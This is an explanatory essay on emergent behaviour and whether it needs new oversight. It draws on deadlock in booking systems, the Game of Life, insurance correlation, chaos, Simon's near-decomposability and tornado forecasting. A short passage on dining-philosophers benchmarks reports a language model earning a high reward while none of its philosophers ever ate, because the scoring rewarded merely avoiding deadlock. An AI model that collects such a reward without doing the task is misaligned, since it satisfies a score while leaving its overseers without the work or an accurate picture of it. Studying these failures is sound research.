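# Emergent behaviour in complex systems: when it is dangerous, and whether it needs new oversight

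## What emergence means

Emergent behaviour, or emergence, is behaviour that the parts of a whole produce by interacting and do not show in isolation. Moving air and water vapour can form a tornado that tears the roofs off houses. Depositors who each withdraw their savings as a precaution can together ruin a sound bank. Starlings that each steer by a few neighbours form a harmless flock. Buyers and sellers who know little beyond their own business arrive at a market price, which shops and factories use to plan.

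Harmful emergent behaviour is a practical problem for anyone whose job is to keep a system safe, including bank supervisors, aviation regulators and people who test AI models. These overseers often examine parts one at a time, such as one bank's accounts, one valve or one program. If harm can arise from the interaction of parts that each pass inspection, overseers need to work out what they should inspect.

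Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues give an example from computing in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a chapter on networks of computers that sense and control physical equipment. A seat-reservation system runs two types of process, and each process needs two locks, one on the money and one on the seats. Only one process can hold a lock at a time. Type A takes the money lock first, and type B takes the seat lock first. Processes of the same type run together without trouble. When the two types run side by side, though, a type A process sometimes holds the money lock while a type B process holds the seat lock. Each then waits for the other, and the system stops permanently, which engineers call a deadlock. Testing each type separately would not reveal the problem, however long the tests ran.

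### Levels, feedback and downward causation

The micro level is the level of the parts, and the macro level is the level of the whole. Which level something belongs to depends on the question, so a bank is the whole in a study of its branches but a part in a study of the banking system. Some properties of a whole, called resultant properties, are of the same kind as those of its parts. For example, the weight of a lorry's load is the sum of the weights of its crates. Resultant properties pose no special problem for oversight, because an inspector can weigh the crates and add up the results.

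Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than one part of it, fails or does widespread harm. Emergence is only one source of this risk. An earthquake that flattens every bank in a city is a systemic event, even though it does not depend on the banks interacting.

Scientists describe a system at the macro level by coarse-graining, which means replacing the state of every part with a few macro variables. In a gas, for example, temperature is a single number that stands in for the velocities of an enormous number of molecules. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the economy as another example. Forecasters predict recessions, imperfectly, from stock prices, unemployment and interest rates, without tracking every individual. Coarse-graining works to the extent that each level runs nearly independently of the levels above and below it,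 a condition the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. Positive feedback amplifies a disturbance. In a bank run, for example, withdrawals drain the bank's cash, and the shortage frightens other depositors into withdrawing too. Negative feedback reduces a disturbance, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room.

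In downward causation, the whole constrains or controls the behaviour of its parts. Cars form a traffic jam, for example, and the jam then determines the speed of each car in it. Kopetz and colleagues conjecture that emergent behaviour is likely wherever such a feedback loop forms between the whole and its parts. They also allow for a cascade, in which a change in one part triggers changes in others, as in an avalanche or an epidemic. In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, Fromm bases his classification on feedback. The lowest class is ordinary machines, which have no feedback from the whole to the parts and which he rates predictable. Next come systems with simple positive or negative feedback, which he rates predictable in principle though not in every detail. The systems above them have many feedback loops, and he rates these chaotic or not predictable at all.

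The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued against downward causation on the grounds that the causal powers of the parts already settle what happens, which leaves none for the whole to exert. Kopetz and colleagues answer that the parts and the whole restrict different things. Physics limits what a car can do at all, and the jam limits which of those things it can do at this moment. *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of lecture slides by Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, avoids the puzzle by adding a rule at the micro level. In heavy traffic, a faster car cannot overtake a slower one, so it has to brake. This rule encodes the jam's influence without mentioning the jam. For safety purposes, it is enough to treat downward causation as ordinary feedback of this sort.

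### Weak and strong emergence

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Emergent Properties* describes emergent things as both dependent on their parts and autonomous from them. Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy is possible, and the two main varieties of emergence come from that disagreement.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the weaker variety exactly. The parts of a system change according to a rule, which Bedau calls the microdynamic. A macrostate of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state plus whatever later reaches the system from outside, including chance events. Simulating means applying the rule repeatedly, each time to the previous result, so a longer forecast takes more calculation. By contrast, the formula for a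 stone falling in a vacuum gives its position after ten seconds with no more calculation than its position after one.

Bedau illustrates the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, repeats its shape every four steps and moves one cell diagonally each time, so anyone who has watched one cycle can predict where a lone glider will be at any later step. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, has turned into five stable blocks, a blinking figure, a glider and some unstable debris after 100 steps. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run the game and watch.

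Strong emergence is a much larger claim. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. (His test for weak emergence is looser than Bedau's, requiring only that the phenomenon be unexpected given the lower-level principles.) He finds one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and supports it with two thought experiments. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. He sees no compelling evidence of other cases, though he allows that quantum measurement might be one. He thinks a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could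 work out the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

Bedau is harsher, calling strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" because it gives the whole a causal power that by definition does not come from the parts. He also looked for science that uses the idea and found philosophers citing the same few papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about twenty-five years old by then.

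Answering safety questions does not require settling this dispute. Tornadoes, traffic jams and market crashes are the kind of phenomenon that even Chalmers, who believes in strong emergence, thinks can be deduced in principle. A bank panic involves fear, which is a conscious state, but a supervisor can deal with the panic without explaining what fear feels like, because the supervisor needs to know how many people will queue at the counter.

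Weakly emergent outcomes can be derived in principle, but that is little help to a supervisor. Deriving one ahead of time requires knowing the rule each part follows, each part's starting state and whatever will disturb the system along the way. It also requires a computer that can simulate the system faster than it runs. Without these, a weakly emergent disaster arrives with as little warning as a strongly emergent one would.

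Philosophers say that in weak emergence the macro level supervenes on the micro level, which means that the whole cannot differ without some difference in the parts or their arrangement. Kopetz and colleagues point out that this helps in diagnosing failures, since every change in the behaviour of the whole has a trace at the micro level. But many different arrangements of parts can produce the same macro behaviour, so a road authority that finds and removes one cause of traffic jams may still face jams from other causes.

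### Three definitions, tried on a gas and a traffic jam

Besides the split between weak and strong emergence, authors disagree about which phenomena count as emergent, and Krakauer and colleagues concede that no single definition is generally accepted. Three proposed definitions differ in important ways.

Kopetz and colleagues define emergence by conceptual novelty. A phenomenon of the whole is emergent exactly when explaining it requires concepts that do not exist in the world of the isolated parts. They deliberately leave out the observer's surprise. If surprise counted, two observers with different knowledge would classify the same event differently, and emergence would no longer be a property of the system.

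In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère propose a test for emergence based on surprise. They wanted a practical test for their field, which builds lifelike systems out of software and robots, in the spirit of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A system passes if its designer has specified local interactions between components in one language, an observer who knows the design describes the running system in a second language, and the observer cannot readily see how the interactions produce the behaviour described. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules met these conditions in 1987, when people were amazed to see the flock part smoothly around obstacles. By the time of the paper, computer graphics had made the effect familiar, and the three researchers thought that an observer could now fail the flock. They also failed a robot that follows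 walls by combining a routine for seeking walls with another for avoiding obstacles, because anyone who knows the two routines can guess the result.

Krakauer and colleagues, writing to test claims about language models, say emergence requires a coarse-graining and a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a fluid using bulk quantities, without tracking the position and momentum of every particle as molecular dynamics must. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden.

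They trace this idea to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but he rejected the "constructionist" view that someone who knew those laws could use them to rebuild the rest of science. *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, a retrospective by eight scientists, gives the example of chemistry, which is subject to the laws of physics although nobody can infer the field of chemistry from physics. Anderson attributed this to what physicists call broken symmetry. The laws that govern water molecules favour no direction in space, and liquid water looks the same in every direction, but an ice crystal does not. Krakauer and colleagues interpret "different" as referring to the new variables and rules that a scientist needs once there are enough parts.

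Applied to the temperature of a gas and to a traffic jam, the definitions come apart.

| Definition | Temperature of a gas | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|
| New concept (Kopetz and colleagues) | Emergent if temperature is a concept that a single molecule lacks, which is open to dispute | Emergent: a car alone on a road has a speed but no queue |
| Surprise (Ronald and colleagues) | Not emergent for anyone who has learned how molecular motion produces heat | Emergent for someone who sees a simulated jam form without an accident; not for a traffic engineer |
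| Shorter description that predicts (Krakauer and colleagues) | Emergent: a few bulk variables replace every molecule | Emergent as far as the density and flow of traffic predict where the jam will go |

Rushby and Fromm disagree about the first row. Rushby uses the velocities of atoms and the temperature of a gas as his opening example of two levels that need two languages. Fromm says that temperature can barely be called emergence, because an average of something each part already has, such as the average salary of a profession, belongs to the parts as much as to the whole. He considers pressure a better candidate, because one particle has no pressure. Temperature reflects the average energy of motion of the molecules, and a single molecule does have energy of motion, so whether temperature counts as emergent depends on how finely one divides up concepts. The surprise test strictly applies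 only to a simulated gas, because nobody designed a real one.

An overseer should not use surprise to decide which behaviours to watch, because expected behaviour can also do harm. For example, a traffic jam that everyone predicted can still hold up an ambulance. Surprise is still worth knowing about, because it shows how well prepared the staff are.

The demand for a shorter description is more useful, because people can measure a macro variable that predicts a system's behaviour, and perhaps control it. But as a definition it excludes some troublesome cases. The R pentomino meets Bedau's condition but would not meet the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, because nobody has a short description that predicts its behaviour during its wild phase. A real system that behaved this way would be about the worst thing an overseer could face, so a definition for safety purposes ought to include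 it.

The remaining sense is novelty with respect to the isolated parts, which comes closest to the definition at the head of this section. Its weakness is that it admits too much. Chalmers objects that if emergence means only that the whole has properties which no part has, then even filing cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, raises the same objection and would reserve the word for processes that no calculation can shorten, much as Bedau does. Philosophers have reason to object, but an overseer can tolerate a broad definition, because most of what it includes is benign and can be ruled out by asking who could get hurt.

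### Doubts about the word

Even people who want to keep the word "emergence" have complained about how others use it. Ronald and colleagues observe that when a bank's accounting program behaves unexpectedly, the programmer debugs it, but when a society of simulated agents does so, researchers may record "emergent behaviour" and move on without looking for the cause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human reasoning, prefers to avoid the noun "emergence". In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky (2007) points out that the usual definition, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent explains almost nothing about it. He accepts the verb "emerges". Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, according to the specific model of quantum electrodynamics, and a reader can judge that model on its merits. People can't make any new predictions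 from the noun alone, yet they feel they have learned something. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the sentence loses anything.

This criticism is right about explanations, but it has less force against using the word to sort failures. An overseer decides in advance what the parts are (banks, bolts, programs), and many failures are not emergent relative to those parts. If a bridge falls because one bolt had a crack, an inspector could have found the crack by examining that bolt alone. Calling a failure emergent means claiming that tests on the separate parts would not have shown it, and engineers can often check that claim by running the parts separately and then together.

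Rushby suspects that weak emergence is just a name for behaviour that current theories do not explain, and so reflects our ignorance. Traffic jams look emergent until someone adds the rule about overtaking, and more sophisticated models predict the "phantom" jams that travel along a road as waves. Once people can explain a quality, he says, it becomes resultant rather than emergent. Part of the disagreement is over the word's definition, since for Kopetz and colleagues a jam remains emergent however well anyone understands it.

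The remaining question is whether the need to simulate lies in the system or in the people who study it. Bedau says it lies in the system. His definition depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, whether or not anybody has looked for one, and even a being with limitless computing speed would have to go through the steps. The Game of Life is good evidence for his view. Conway proved that gliders and other patterns can act as the logic gates of a universal computer, and Turing had already shown that no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. So no general shortcut exists for Life. Nobody has a similar proof for banks and motorways, and Rushby may well turn out to be right in some of those cases.

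An overseer has to act before that is known, and ignorance can cause harm too. In his slides, Rushby attributes emergent misbehaviour to engineers not fully knowing which requirements they will come to care about, what each component can do, or how the components interact. Suppose engineers verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. When they join all three, some behaviour of C, perhaps a failure they had allowed for when they checked Q, disturbs the exchange between A and B. P then fails even though A and B are working correctly and C's behaviour is acceptable for Q. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

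Calling a behaviour emergent is useful to an overseer only when its mechanism is also known. Programs that ran perfectly alone sometimes froze when run together, a failure known as deadlock, and at first nobody could say why. After a full explanation arrived around 1970, a reviewer could compare two programs and look for locks that they take in opposite orders. Kopetz and colleagues add that when two processes reach the same lock at the same instant, there is no theory for predicting which will get it, so the moment of any particular deadlock may stay unpredictable. The reviewer does not need to know the moment, because this deadlock cannot occur if every process takes the money lock before the seat lock.

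## Whether predictable parts make a predictable whole

The booking programs that freeze when run together are about as predictable as parts can be. Each follows a fixed list of instructions, and an engineer who reads the list knows what the program will do on its own. But both predictable and erratic parts can make either a predictable or an erratic whole, so an overseer cannot stop at checking the parts.

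| | Predictable whole | Unpredictable whole |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable parts | A clock | Conway's Game of Life; a double pendulum |
| Unpredictable parts | The air in a room; a life insurer's yearly claims | An outbreak of disease that starts from one case |

In a clock, each wheel turns the next by a fixed ratio, and a small error in one wheel stays small. Emergent behaviour can even be more dependable than the parts that produce it. Kopetz and colleagues describe networked computers that regularly exchange clock readings, calculate a common time from them and reset their clocks to match. The method works as long as the network has more than three times as many clocks as faulty clocks, so four clocks can cope with one faulty clock and seven with two. Kopetz and colleagues count this common time as emergent because it survives the failure of a single clock.

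### Averaging, and how correlation spoils it

*Prediction* (2010) puts the number of air molecules in an office room at about 10²⁵, each on a path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions. The pressure on the window still hardly changes, because it depends on an enormous number of impacts, and the harder and softer ones cancel out. Life insurers rely on the same effect to estimate how many customers will die this year without knowing which ones.

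How well the cancelling works depends on the number of parts and on how far they vary together. Let s² be the variance of one part, which is the average squared distance from its expected value, so that s is its typical spread. Let r be the correlation between any two parts, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the average of N parts is then

s² [(1 − r)/N + r].

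The formula follows from the variance of the parts' total, which contains N terms of s², one for each part, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair of different parts. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average. The first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the second does not.

If 10,000 independent parts each have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard deviation of s/100. If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.01, that figure rises to about s/10, roughly the same as for 99 independent parts, and adding more parts barely reduces it.

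Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who each have a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year. It expects 100 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so 130 deaths would make a very bad year. Even a correlation of 0.01 between deaths raises the standard deviation to about 100. At that correlation, one customer's death raises the estimated chance of any other customer's death from 1 per cent to almost 2. An epidemic in one year out of ten could produce this correlation, with about 67 deaths in an ordinary year and 400 in an epidemic year.

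The insurer could not discover the correlation by examining customers one at a time, because each customer's risk, averaged over good and bad years, is 1 per cent whether or not the deaths are correlated. The correlation is between pairs of customers, and it may barely show in nine years out of ten. The same arithmetic applies to banks whose loans go bad together.

A Society of Actuaries report warns the profession that insurance, pensions and health care are not "well-behaved like planets and dice". The warning is fair where customers share a hazard or influence one another, but it applies less to deaths from unrelated causes, which the usual methods handle well.

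Correlation can also steady a system if it is negative. Nobody knows who will win at a poker table, but the players' winnings and losses add up to zero because each player's gain is another's loss.

Averaging helps, however, only if the behaviour of the whole depends on the average. A chain's strength depends on its weakest link. If each of 10,000 links has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking, independently of the rest, the chain has a 63 per cent chance of breaking.

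### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A single pendulum swings regularly enough to run a clock. But when a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first and both start with a large swing, the pair moves so erratically that two almost identical starts soon lead to very different motions. This is an example of chaos, in which motion follows exact rules but small errors grow exponentially.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, give the rate of growth. An initial error e becomes roughly e·exp(Lt) after time t, where L, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly nearby starting points separate. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of D, the forecast is good for a time of about

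(1/L) · ln(D/e).

Because of the logarithm, even much better instruments extend forecasts only modestly. In the logistic map, a standard example, each number x gives the next one by the rule 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943. For this rule L is ln 2, so errors double at each step on average. Someone who knows the starting number to within a millionth can forecast to within 0.1 for about 17 steps. A measurement a million times more precise extends that to about 37 steps.

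For comparison, the error of a clock that gains one second every day grows in proportion to time. If the clock were a million times more accurate, it would stay within any given tolerance for a million times as long.

The formula holds only while the error is small, and L is a long-run average, so some starting conditions allow longer forecasts than others. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rule. Boffetta and colleagues point out that people rarely know the laws of a real system in full detail, which adds another source of error. A short horizon may still be useful. Storm forecasters, for example, need only give people time to reach shelter.

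### Rules with no shortcut

The Game of Life can be hard to predict even without measurement error. Every cell is either alive or dead, so anyone can copy a starting pattern exactly. But Bedau could find out what the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, would do only by running it and watching. It settles down after 1,103 steps, by which time it has 116 living cells and has sent off six gliders, and nothing about the five starting cells suggests those numbers.

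The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. According to *Computational Irreducibility*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, predicting everything an irreducible system does takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself. Wolfram thinks that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is irreducible, and on the Wolfram Science website he suspects the same of human trains of thought. This is a conjecture, and proofs of irreducibility exist for only a few systems.

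In Conway's Game of Life, no method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether a given pattern will ever appear. This follows from the proof that Life's patterns can act as a universal computer. Particular starting patterns, such as a lone glider, are still easy to predict.

Even a system's designer can misjudge what it will do. In 1970 Conway conjectured that no finite pattern in Life could grow without limit, and he offered fifty dollars for a proof either way. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper won the money that November with a "gun", a pattern that emits a new glider every 30 steps indefinitely. Conway later said he had hoped for such a result, but he could not tell whether it was possible, even though he knew every rule of the game.

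Irreducibility matters less to someone who does not need to know everything the system does. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on 256 systems simpler than Life. Each is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. They merged the cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block and looked for a rule that predicts how the simplified row changes without using the discarded detail. A rule succeeded if running the full system and then simplifying gave the same result as simplifying first and then running the rule.

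They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. One of the 240, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule: a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. Large clumps of 1s therefore shrink steadily from the edges until they vanish, regardless of the fine detail. The figure of 240 somewhat overstates how much became predictable, since some of the block rules are as complicated as the originals.

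Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible. The simple prediction they found for it is that the sequence 01010 can be present at the start but never arises afterwards. They call the resulting behaviour trivial, and as physics it is, but it could matter to a safety inspector. If 01010 stood for a dangerous state, the inspector could rule it out for good by checking that the starting row didn't contain it, without forecasting anything else.

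### Deadlock and timing

Kopetz and colleagues' booking system is unpredictable even though it involves neither chaos nor a long computation. Each of its two locks is a semaphore, a counter that starts at 1. A process that needs the lock checks the counter. If it is 1, the process reduces it to 0 and continues, and if it is 0, the process waits. When a process has finished with the lock, it sets the counter back to 1.

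The system freezes when both counters are at 0 and each process is waiting for a counter that only the other can raise. If the type B process had started a moment later, the type A process would have taken both locks, finished, and released them, and both bookings would have gone through.

Kopetz and colleagues note that each process is deterministic but the system as a whole is not. The programs determine what each process does next, but not which process acts first. That depends on when customers click, how the operating system divides its time and, if two processes try to act at the same moment, the hardware.

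Timing can also hide the fault when people test the whole system. Suppose one process of each type starts at a random moment in every second, and each needs a microsecond to get from its first lock to its second. The two processes deadlock only if they start within a microsecond of each other. The chance of that is about two in a million each second, so the system freezes about once every six days. A one-day test would miss the fault 84 per cent of the time.

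Computer scientists teach the same trap using the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, nobody can eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the seats to copies of a language model and had them all move at the same time. With five philosophers, the rate of deadlock ranged from 25 per cent of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent. The two researchers attribute the deadlocks to symmetry, because agents that are alike and follow the same sensible plan reach for the same side together. This is another case of correlation, and here some randomness in the parts makes the whole safer.

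Breaking the symmetry also worked. When the instructions told even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not deadlock in any of 20 runs. The samples are small, and the result for GPT-5.2 is statistically indistinguishable from random play. The benchmark also counts a deadlock once every fork is held and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down, which is a looser standard than the booking system's permanent halt.

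A system can avoid deadlock without getting anything done. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the model Mistral-Small 24B received an average reward of 0.827 with five philosophers, although none of them ever ate. The scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock, whether or not any philosopher ate.

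### Event, frequency and kind

Erratic parts make an erratic whole when the system amplifies a chance event before other chance events can cancel it. Suppose each person who catches a disease infects either nobody or three others, with equal probability. An outbreak that starts from one case dies out if that person infects nobody, or if all three of the new chains of infection die out. The probability q of dying out therefore satisfies q = ½ + ½q³, which gives about 0.62. Otherwise the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. Of two identical towns with one case each, one can have an epidemic and the other none, because the first person infected three others in one town and nobody in the other. But if twenty travellers bring the disease at the same time, the outbreak dies out only if all twenty chains do. The chance of that is about 1 in 15,000, so an epidemic is almost certain.

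Nobody can predict whether a particular town with a single case will have an epidemic. But it is possible to predict that about 38 in 100 such towns will have one, and that each town will usually have either a few cases or a great many. People who call a system unpredictable often mean only that they cannot predict individual events. They may still be able to predict how often those events will happen and what kind of behaviour to expect.

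| System | Single event | Frequency | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | The value 100 steps ahead is out of reach without about 30 digits of precision | About 20 per cent of values fall below 0.1 | Values always stay between 0 and 1 |
| Booking system | Nobody can say when it will next freeze | About once in six days, on the timings assumed above | It can freeze, but not if every process takes the locks in the same order |
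| Game of Life | In general, only running it will tell | Anyone can run many random starts and count | No general method exists, but no influence travels faster than one cell per step |

These predictions serve different purposes. Evacuating a building requires predicting a particular event, at least roughly. An insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs to know how often such events happen. An engineer who wants to make a failure impossible needs to know what kind of failure it is. The speed limit in Life shows how useful a prediction of kind can be. No pattern can affect anything on the far side of a gap of 100 empty cells in fewer than about 100 steps, so the width of the gap sets a minimum time before any effect can arrive.

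An estimated frequency is only as reliable as the record behind it. A system that has run for 1,000 days without a failure could still have a true rate of one failure in 330 days, since a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of running for 1,000 days without failing. A frequency may also change without warning when the parts become more correlated, as the insurer's does in an epidemic. Predictions of kind can fail too, as Conway's did. They are more reliable when they rest on a proof that something cannot happen than when the only evidence is that nobody has seen it happen yet.

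### When studying the parts is enough

Studying the parts separately works well for many systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used the example of a building to explain when this works. The building's outside walls let no heat through, thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

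Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room is affected only by the overall temperatures of the other rooms. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

Mathematically, the system can be written as a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles. It is nearly decomposable if the large numbers all fall within blocks, one for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or very small. A thin gas is almost fully decomposable because its molecules hardly affect one another, and it becomes less decomposable as it gets denser.

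Simon admits that very few conceivable systems meet this condition, but he argues that those that do are common in nature and society. Employees deal mostly with their own department, for example, and the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and some broad averages. In the economy, he makes one exception for household consumption, which is strongly linked to most industries. He also allows that there may be a selection effect, since complex systems without this structure might exist and matter a great deal but be hard for people to notice or understand. Overseers should take that possibility seriously, because the systems that are easiest to inspect part by part may not be the ones that cause the most harm.

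The condition also depends on time. Someone who checks one room can predict its behaviour for the next few hours, but not for next week. If the parts influence one another within minutes, inspecting each part once a year is little help in predicting the whole.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the further objection that non-linearity makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. In a non-linear system, effects are not proportional to causes, so a weak link can have a large effect. Very little heat passes through a thick wall, but a spark that gets through a crack and lands on paper can set the next room on fire. Similarly, the two types of process in the booking system share only two counters that read 0 or 1. This is about as weak a link as a designer could make, but it is enough to stop the whole system.

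Overseers also can't be sure that they know about all the links between parts. Kopetz and colleagues warn of hidden channels, through which one part affects another without the designers' knowledge. Attackers have extracted secrets from smart cards, for instance, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation, a path that isn't shown on any diagram of the card's connections. Engineers can sometimes prove that components will be compatible once combined, but such a proof covers only the links they wrote down.

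A practical way to look for other links between the parts is to disturb one part and time how long the rest take to react. This works for heat in a building, but less well for links that appear only under stress, such as the fear that leads one bank's depositors to withdraw their money after another bank has failed.

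## Tornadoes: hazardous emergence in nature

Tornadoes are an example of hazardous emergence, which is emergent behaviour that can seriously harm people. The United States reports about 1,200 tornadoes a year (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025), so forecasters there can check their methods against a long record.

### How a supercell makes a tornado

The deadliest tornadoes come from supercells, which are long-lived thunderstorms with a rotating updraught. Fischer, Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Supercell Tornadogenesis*, divide tornado formation in these storms into four stages.

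The first stage depends on wind shear, a change in the wind's speed or direction with height. When the wind a kilometre up is much faster than the wind at the ground, the air in between rolls about a horizontal axis, like a pencil rolled between two palms. The storm's updraught lifts some of this rolling air and tilts it upright, and the whole updraught begins to turn. Low pressure inside the turning updraught draws up air from below, including air that would not rise by itself.

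This tilting can't produce rotation at the ground, because the air is already rising away from it as it tilts. Rotation at the ground develops in the second stage, and in simulations it usually comes from a downdraught. Rain-cooled air sinks beside warmer, lighter air, and the difference in weight makes the air roll. Part of the roll tilts upright as the sinking air nears the ground. This leaves irregular patches of weak rotation that have not yet formed a vortex.

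In the third stage the patches merge, and the updraught stretches them into a tall, narrow column. The column spins faster as it narrows, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. Without friction, the speed of the air is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. Air circling at 5 metres per second a kilometre from the centre would therefore reach 50 metres per second, or about 112 miles per hour, if the storm drew it in to 100 metres.

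The fourth stage depends on friction with the ground, which makes the winds there more violent. Friction slows the circling air in the lowest few metres, so the air pushes outward less strongly, while the low pressure at the centre pulls it inward as hard as before. The air rushes in and shoots upward. From then on, the tornado tilts rolling air near the ground without the downdraught. Kopetz and colleagues expected emergent behaviour in systems with this kind of feedback between a whole and its parts.

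Meteorologists understand the first stage best and are much less sure how the patches near the ground develop and combine. Few instruments measure the wind there in enough detail, and much of the account comes from simulations that represent turbulence and raindrops imperfectly. Radar offers some support for this account. In a combined record of nine tornadoes, strong rotation tended to begin near the ground and build upward, or to appear at all heights within about a minute, even though the visible funnel seems to descend from the cloud.

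Most supercells produce no tornado, because the later stages of tornado formation can fail in several ways. The air from the downdraught may be too cold and heavy for the updraught to lift. The growing vortex may drift out from under the updraught. Falling pressure in the vortex can also reverse the upward pull and make air sink into it, weakening the vortex. Forecasters can rarely observe these processes as they happen, and Fischer and colleagues say that it is still extremely difficult to predict which storms in a favourable environment will produce tornadoes.

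### Days, hours and minutes ahead

Forecasters can nevertheless predict a good deal about tornadoes, and the predictions get more specific as the time gets shorter.

| Time ahead | What forecasters issue | What they look for | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three or four days | An outlook for a large region | Unstable air and strong wind shear in weather models | Where storms will form |
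| Two hours or more, if all goes well | A tornado watch, usually lasting six to eight hours | Conditions that favour several tornadoes or one intense one | Which storm will produce a tornado |
| Minutes | A tornado warning for the area in a storm's path | Rotation on radar, or a tornado that someone has seen | Whether a tornado will form, if nobody has seen one |

In Matador, Texas, the National Weather Service issued a watch 54 minutes before a tornado touched down. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the warning came only five or six minutes before the tornado hit the town, and a Weather Service forecaster said it was unclear whether the radar had given much notice.

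The Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by its director, Graham (2026). It judges its warnings by three measures. Detection is the share of a tornado's time on the ground that a warning covers, averaged over all tornadoes. Lead time is the average notice for each minute of a tornado, counting minutes without a warning as zero. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows.

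*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) checked these measures for the Commerce Department's inspector general, using data up to 2022.

| Measure | Goal | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At least 72 per cent | Goal missed since 2011 |
| Lead time | At least 13 minutes | Goal missed since 2011 |
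| False alarm ratio | At most 71 per cent | Goal met in nine of twelve years |

NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from the Weather Service's parent agency, includes yearly detection rates between 57 and 64 per cent. Bewley and colleagues found that the current method of calculating lead time gives a result 0.85 minutes, or 12 per cent, higher than an older method. This implies an average lead time of about 8 minutes since 2017. News reports often give about 15 minutes, and much of the difference is probably because the 8-minute average counts tornado time without a warning as zero lead time. If warnings cover 60 per cent of tornado time, an overall average of 8 minutes means an average of about 13 minutes where there was a warning.

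Results for the most dangerous tornadoes are better than the overall average. Meteorologists rate tornadoes from EF0 to EF5 by the damage they do. Those rated EF3 or above made up less than 2.5 per cent of US tornadoes from 2014 to 2023 but caused 76.5 per cent of the deaths (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025, *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies*). Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had met its 13-minute lead-time goal for this group since 2008. Part of that success comes from how lead time is calculated. Each extra minute a fully warned tornado stays on the ground adds half a minute to its average lead time, and strong tornadoes tend to last longer.

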